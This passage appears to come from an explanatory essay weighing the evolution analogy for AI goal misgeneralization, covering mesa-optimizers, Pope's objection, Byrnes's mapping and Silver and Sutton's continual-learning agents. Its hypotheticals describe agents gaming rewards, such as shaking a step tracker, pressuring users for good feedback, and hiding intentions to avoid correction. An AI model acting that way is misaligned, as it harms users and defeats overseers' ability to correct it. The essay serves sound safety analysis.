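The experiments with coins, keys and graders directly test whether trained agents learn the wrong goal. An older argument for expecting this is based on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but they evolved appetites and affections instead of a wish for descendants. When conditions changed, those motives no longer reliably led people to have more descendants. Training an AI for good behaviour might likewise produce one that behaves well in training but has a different goal.

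### The argument and its strongest version

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this argument. A base optimizer, such as a training algorithm, searches for a system that scores well on a base objective. Sometimes the system it finds is a mesa-optimizer, which itself searches through possible plans and ranks them by its own objective. This second objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, much as running right did in CoinRun, and nobody wrote it.

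Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimizer and human brains to mesa-optimizers, so a person's decision not to have children may be a case where the brain's objective diverges from evolution's. They call the analogy evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more heavily on the analogy with evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody watching early humans would have predicted ice cream or the sweetener sucralose. They call the link between an AI's training and its eventual concerns "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle" (quoted in Hanson, 2025, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*).

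Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that evolution didn't simply make people want descendants because it is hard to build a mind that can reason from a meal to its effect on reproduction. Even evolutionary theorists find those links difficult to work out. A liking for sweet food needs no such reasoning. For the same reason, a limited learner in the optimal reward experiments did better with a reward other than fitness.

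### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution changes the genome, whereas AI training adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up.) The genome sets up a brain's learning process and its rewards. The brain then learns during its lifetime, and death wipes out whatever it learned, apart from what it passed on through culture. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.

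Pope concludes that people in ancestral and modern environments are separate training runs, rather than one trained system given new inputs. Each person learns from birth in the environment of their time, with much the same innate rewards. A taste for ice cream therefore doesn't show what a trained model will do after its release.

A child who grows up near an ice cream shop is more like a new agent learning from a reward tuned elsewhere than like a finished model in a new setting. Developers who reuse a grader on new tasks also risk rewarding the wrong behavior, but the human case is much weaker evidence about whether a finished model will keep its goals.

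Pope also concludes more broadly that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI if its mechanism does not apply. He imagines a carmaker run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, and other carmakers can learn almost nothing from that. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from comparable cases. A reply to Mowshowitz defends the example on the grounds that a superficial likeness supports no inference when the causes are entirely different.

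A rough calculation, which is not from either side, shows that the broader claim should change estimates only a little even if it is true. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often training produces the wrong goals and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. One observed failure raises the expected rate from 1/2 to 2/3. That is the most a single case can raise it from this starting point, and it assumes that evolution and AI training are equally good examples of the same thing. If they are only loosely related, the increase is smaller.

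Pope also argues that the brain's rewards are not defined in terms of fitness, whereas AI developers can reward the behaviour they actually want. This is partly true, but the difference is one of degree, although it is large. Developers can't measure good behaviour directly either, so they reward proxies such as a passed test or a rater's approval. These proxies are usually closer to the developers' objective than sweetness is to reproductive success, and developers can replace them during training.

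In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman proposes a mapping that would restore some of the analogy. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, corresponds to evolution, and a single session with the finished model corresponds to a lifetime. A released model in an unfamiliar setting would then resemble a person in modern surroundings. Buckman admits that the mapping fits poorly in two respects, since language models have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn.

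### The size of the genome and the origin of kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the contrast between evolution and training. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they put the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over a thousand times as much. Storage size doesn't measure useful information, but evolution clearly had far less capacity to work with.

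They think this makes gradient descent less likely than evolution to produce real honesty and friendship. Evolution could not store a complete guide to when lying helps, so genes for real honesty and friendship were a simple way to make people look like good allies. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need for that shortcut. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, speculates that empathy arose because early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a template, and came to feel some of the pain they imagined. An AI has no humanlike brain to use as a template when it starts to learn about people.

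The two uses of evolution are in slight tension, because human history is supposed to be similar enough to AI training to show that goals diverge, yet different enough that kindness won't recur. The two claims are consistent if evolution shows only that many sets of motives can produce the same behaviour in training. But that does not show that the motives will be bad, and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the step from odd preferences to serious misalignment barely justified.

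Hanson objects that the same argument would give people reason to fear their own distant descendants, since any descendants who change through selection or training would also have unpredictable wants. The supplement's account of kindness contains an answer, which is that human descendants, unlike an AI, would start with much the same brains as ours. Hanson sees less of a difference because he thinks culture already makes human desires very pliable.

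### Did humans fail by evolution's standard?

Some critics deny that evolved human drives have failed to serve reproductive fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence raised fitness enormously, and that contraception is not new because condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) says that most people want a future with many people like themselves in it. It also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because other pursuits did so much to keep children alive. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that even sucralose brings people closer to evolution's goals.

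These replies are mostly about the success of the species, while selection compares individuals. Eight billion people can exist even though many of them, as the Swedish family records suggest, have fewer descendants than they could. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares answers that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value, which does not depend on population size. If an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness, he argues, the future would not be particularly good.

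Another objection to the evolution argument is that fitness was never the target. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts, and that what selection favours depends on the conditions. The essay rejects a strong form of the evolution argument on these grounds but accepts a weaker one. However, some AI training has changing targets too, since an agent that trains against other learning agents also faces changing demands.

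AI training may resemble dog breeding more than wild evolution. *The Selfish Machine* likens AI development to domestication, in which people decide which animals reproduce. Breeders have selected most dogs for friendliness, and companies likewise try to remove unwanted behaviour from their models. The paper warns of grave danger, however, if AIs "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Breeding shows that deliberate selection can produce a friendly temperament, but it is weaker evidence about AIs that could outwit their developers.

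### Byrnes's mapping

Steven Byrnes also uses the human example, but he compares AI training to a person's lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he treats innate drives such as hunger and pain as the reward function. What a person wants at a given moment depends on a learned value function, which estimates future reward like the critic in CoinRun.

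Hubinger and colleagues take contraception as evidence that a trained mind acquired the wrong goal. In Byrnes's mapping, however, people who enjoy sex without having children have learned exactly what their innate reward encourages, and the reward is a poor guide to fitness.

His example of a wrong learned goal is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The reward function would score the drug highly, but the person acts on a value function that rates it as bad. If the value function's estimate is −5 and the actual reward would be +10, the person never takes the drug, so experience never corrects the estimate. Some people also change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Refusing the drug is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who wrote the reward function and expected the agent to follow it would conclude that training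 had failed.

Byrnes also thinks most people have innate social drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding for their own sake, so human kindness is not purely an accident of learning. An agent without such a reward would learn how people feel and treat this as useful information. Nobody yet knows how to write those drives into a reward function, and he says he is among those still trying.

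He treats language models as a separate case because they first learn by predicting human text. In a given context, a model tends to write what people wrote there in its training text, with no reward involved. He therefore takes a language model's apparent niceness as some real evidence, while expecting later reinforcement learning to weaken it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider imitation weaker evidence, because a mind can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

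### The mappings side by side

Byrnes was answering *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which proposes agents that learn continually from the effects of their actions. A health assistant might receive rewards based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. The user's feedback would keep adjusting the network, so the reward would not be fixed, although a simpler agent could have the same design without the adjustment. The table compares both versions with human evolution (using Byrnes's mapping) and with a language model trained on graded tasks.

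| | Human evolution | Language model on graded tasks | Continual learner, fixed reward | Silver and Sutton's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer objective | Fitness | What developers intend | What the designer intends | What the user wants |
| Reward | Innate drives | The grader's score | A fixed formula, such as recorded steps | Signals that user feedback selects and combines |
| What is learned | One person's habits, skills and aims | Network weights, starting from imitation of text | Policy and value estimates | Policy and value estimates |
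| Correction of the reward | Slight, once a generation | Whenever developers change the grader | None | Whenever the user gives feedback |
| Correction of what is learned | Throughout life | During training, usually not after release | Continual | Continual |
| Foresight about new environments | None | Partial, with deliberate testing | Partial at first, then less | Partial, and the user can react |

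The comparison with humans best fits an AI that keeps learning from a fixed reward. Humans also keep learning in surroundings their drives were not adjusted for, and evolution changes those drives so slowly that they are effectively fixed within one lifetime. Evolved drives therefore support a fairly specific prediction that such an AI will get better at collecting whatever its reward measures, including in ways that no longer serve the objective, much as gannets do when they follow fishing boats.

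The comparison with evolved drives fits the language model worst. Its weights usually don't change after release, so the main question is how a finished policy behaves on new inputs. CoinRun tests that directly, and the reward-seeking experiments test what a model aims to satisfy. Both are better evidence about such a model than anything in human history. Evolution is more relevant when developers train the next model with the old grader, because the grader then works like an innate drive.

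### Can user feedback repair the reward?

Silver and Sutton treat continual adjustment as a safety benefit. They argue that a fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, while their agent could notice people's distress, and its reward could change before much harm occurred. They expect trial and error to correct many bad rewards, but say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

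In a footnote, they describe the user's feedback as the overall objective and the combined signals as an intrinsic reward function built to serve it. This is the optimal reward problem again, except that the search over rewards continues while the agent is in use. Once the user responds to what happens in a new environment, it therefore becomes a tuning environment too, which removes one cause of the failures in earlier cases.

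Byrnes's main objection is that choosing cleverly among rewards doesn't help if every available reward leads a capable agent to do something terrible. He calls a set with 100 adjustable weights a "100-dimensional snake pit". In one of his examples, an agent takes the user's step tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker.

As an invented example, suppose the user can walk 10,000 steps a day, while the shaker records 100,000. With a weight of w per recorded step, walking earns 10,000w and the shaker earns 100,000w. The shaker earns more for every positive w, a weight of zero gives the agent no reason to encourage walking, and a negative weight punishes walking. Since no value of w is good, feedback can't find one.

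A richer set of reward functions might contain a solution. The reward could count steps only while a sensor on the user's chest shows a raised heart rate, so that shaking the step counter would earn nothing. Silver and Sutton's neural network could represent such a rule. But Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to get around each fix, for instance by forcing the user to exercise. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward has the same weakness, since the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback.

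He agrees that developers can now fix many such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding its intentions. Rewards that cover only the next hour might reduce the danger, but they would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

The tracker example proves that some sets of rewards contain no good option, and Byrnes's other examples make it plausible that many do not. The examples don't prove this for every set, and Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists. Silver and Sutton give no reason to think that the set they describe contains one.

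### What evidence could settle

Whether humans count as a success by fitness depends largely on the measure chosen, and more data on birth rates would not resolve it, though other disagreements are about facts.

People disagree about whether anyone can predict the wrong goals in advance. In a comment on Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that sucralose and contraception were predictable kinds of failure. He reasons that a limited agent needs detectors for useful subgoals, such as finding energy-rich food. These detectors check only a few features, so something new that shares those features will set them off. Mayflies that mistake asphalt for water fit this description well. Erich Grunewald replies that this explains simple cases but not peacocks' tails, poetry or monasticism, and that someone may know some failure is likely without knowing which one.

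Researchers could test this by writing down, before training, which substitutes they expect an agent to pursue, then checking whether it pursues them. The record of predictions so far is mixed. Singer and Parmesan were right about the butterflies, but Metoyer badly underestimated how well a penalty for using the reset would work.

Another factual question is whether the habits a language model learns from human text survive heavy reinforcement learning. Comparing saved versions of a model from one training run, as the o3 study did, can show whether the model still shows concern for users when satisfying the grader's criteria would earn more reward. If it does, that would be evidence against the view that imitated habits are superficial and easily removed by training.

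It is hardest to test whether corrections that work on weak systems keep working on strong ones. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares an AI to a general who receives one new soldier a day. His army grows smoothly, but tests done while it is too small for a coup may not show what he will do once it is large enough. The essay also stresses that an AI finds new and better options as it becomes more capable, so goals that fitted its old options may not fit the new ones.

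The philosopher William MacAskill, whose review of the book prompted that essay, puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1–10%. He grants that present work may be insufficient, but sees no case for being confident enough of this to conclude that only a global halt could make a difference. Experiments can narrow the gap by gradually giving agents more power in simulations and checking whether earlier corrections hold, though a capable agent might recognise the simulation.
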